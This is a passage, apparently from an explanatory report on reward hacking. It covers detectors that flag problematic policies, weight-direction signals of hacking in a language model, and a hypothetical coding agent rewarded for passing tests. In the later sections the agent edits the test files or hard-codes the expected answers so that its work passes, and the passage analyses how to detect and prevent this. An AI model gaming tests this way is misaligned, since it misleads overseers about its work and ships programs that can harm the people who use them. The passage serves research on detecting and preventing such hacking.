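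The detectors run the unfamiliar policy and compare, at regular intervals, the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. They measure the difference with either Jensen-Shannon divergence or Hellinger distance, both standard for comparing probability distributions. They then combine the differences across a run by taking the mean or the range (the largest minus the smallest).

Pan and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. The epidemic task has 6 problematic policies and 7 acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs. The best detector ranked 37 of these pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 88.1%.

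| Flawed reward | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging road, misweighting | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging road, scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging road, ontological | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Narrowing road, misweighting | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, ontological | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, so a designer who picked the wrong one could do little better than guessing. The range detector did best on both tasks with ontological errors, while the mean detectors did best on the other three. One possible reason is that averaging would hide a sharp but brief difference between a policy and the trusted one, such as restrictions imposed early in an epidemic. If the pattern held more widely, knowing the class of error would help designers choose a detector, but five tasks are far too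 few to establish that.

The benchmark is also easier than real use in that it excludes ambiguous policies, which are likely to be the hardest to judge. One of the researchers left them out when labelling the policies by their true reward.

### Warning signs in the weights

A change in how training alters the network's weights may also be a warning sign. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, subtracted a model's starting weights from its later ones and found the direction that accounted for most of the change. They compared this direction at steps 20 and 80, using a measure on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

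In a run without hacking, the average similarity was around 0.8 in nearly every type of weight matrix. The average was about 0.2 lower in a run with hacking, and similarity fell below 0.1 in some layers.

This is not yet an early warning. In the same setting, the model exploited the loophole under ordinary training and reached a proxy reward of nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, so a comparison between steps 20 and 80 may show only that it has already changed its strategy. The researchers also knew in which run the model had hacked the reward, and they didn't test whether learning a new honest skill would change the direction of the weights just as sharply.

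Deng and colleagues had more success using the idea to limit hacking. They trained the model briefly on clean examples, recorded the main directions in which its weights moved, and then restricted reinforcement learning to those directions. After two passes through the training data, the true reward was between 0.51 and 0.53 for the restricted models and zero for the model trained without the restriction. These results are preliminary and come from one model with 3 billion parameters and one known loophole in mathematics problems. The method also needs trustworthy examples of the task, which designers may not have when the goal is hard to specify.

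### A coding agent paid for passing tests

Suppose a company wants programs that work for its customers, and it trains a coding agent with a reward of 1 if the agent's program passes ten visible tests and 0 otherwise. The agent can read and edit every file in its working folder, including the tests. The company would ask a different question under each of the four views.

| View | Question | Predicted failure | Confirming observation |
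|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the reward | Which inputs and qualities do the tests leave out? | Programs fail on untested inputs | The pass rate rises on visible tests but not on hidden ones |
| Proxy and goal | Does a higher pass rate still mean better programs near the top? | Usefulness levels off or falls while the pass rate rises | Customers' ratings stop improving, or fall, at the highest pass rates |
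| Exploited part | Which files and processes that affect the score can the agent change? | The agent edits the tests | The program fails when someone runs it against a clean copy of the tests |
| What the system learns | What else could the rewarded behaviour teach the agent? | The agent games other evaluators | It exploits new kinds of loophole more often than a copy trained on sound tests |

The company could answer the first and third questions before training by reading the tests and checking the file permissions. It could partly answer the second by judging a sample of programs from the untrained model, but that sample may contain few programs like those strong training will produce. It can't answer the fourth until it has a trained agent to examine, although results from similar models may suggest what to expect.

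The same failure can fit several classifications. If the agent writes a program that only lists the ten expected answers, the company could call this a scope error, because the tests cover too few inputs, or extremal Goodhart, because passing the tests no longer indicates a working program. An engineer could also call it a weakness in the evaluator. Observing how the program fails is more useful here than choosing a label. A program that lists the answers fails hidden tests but passes a clean copy of the visible ones, whereas one that relied on edited tests will probably fail both. More varied tests would address the first problem, and protecting the test files would address the second.

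None of the four classifications accounts for task difficulty, although it could determine which behaviour training reinforces. Suppose that on an easy task the untrained agent solves the problem honestly in 30% of attempts, lists the expected answers in 1%, and edits the tests in 0.01%. All three earn a reward of 1. In the simple model of training with a KL penalty, outputs with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so if training removes all the failures, about 97% of the remaining attempts are honest.

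If the agent solves a harder task honestly in only 0.1% of attempts, and the other two rates stay the same, about 90% of attempts list the expected answers after the same training. The flaw in the reward and the agent's access to files are the same in both cases. A company using the statistical view could detect the difference, but only by examining passing programs from each task separately.

Real training is more complicated, because a habit reinforced on hard tasks can spread to easy ones. But the predicted direction agrees with Thaman's finding that models hack more often on harder tasks. The company could measure its agent's honest success rate before training, and perhaps remove tasks it almost never solves.

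The classifications also can't list exploits that nobody has thought of. The company may protect the test files but overlook a program that reports the results, as in the virtual display task. A capable model searching for exploits might find this weakness but could miss others.

None of the four indicates how much harm a failure would do, either. An agent might hard-code the expected answers in a program that renames holiday photos or in one that calculates insulin doses. The error in the reward, the exploit and the learned habit could be the same in both cases, so the company would have to look at who uses the program to know whether a failure could kill someone.
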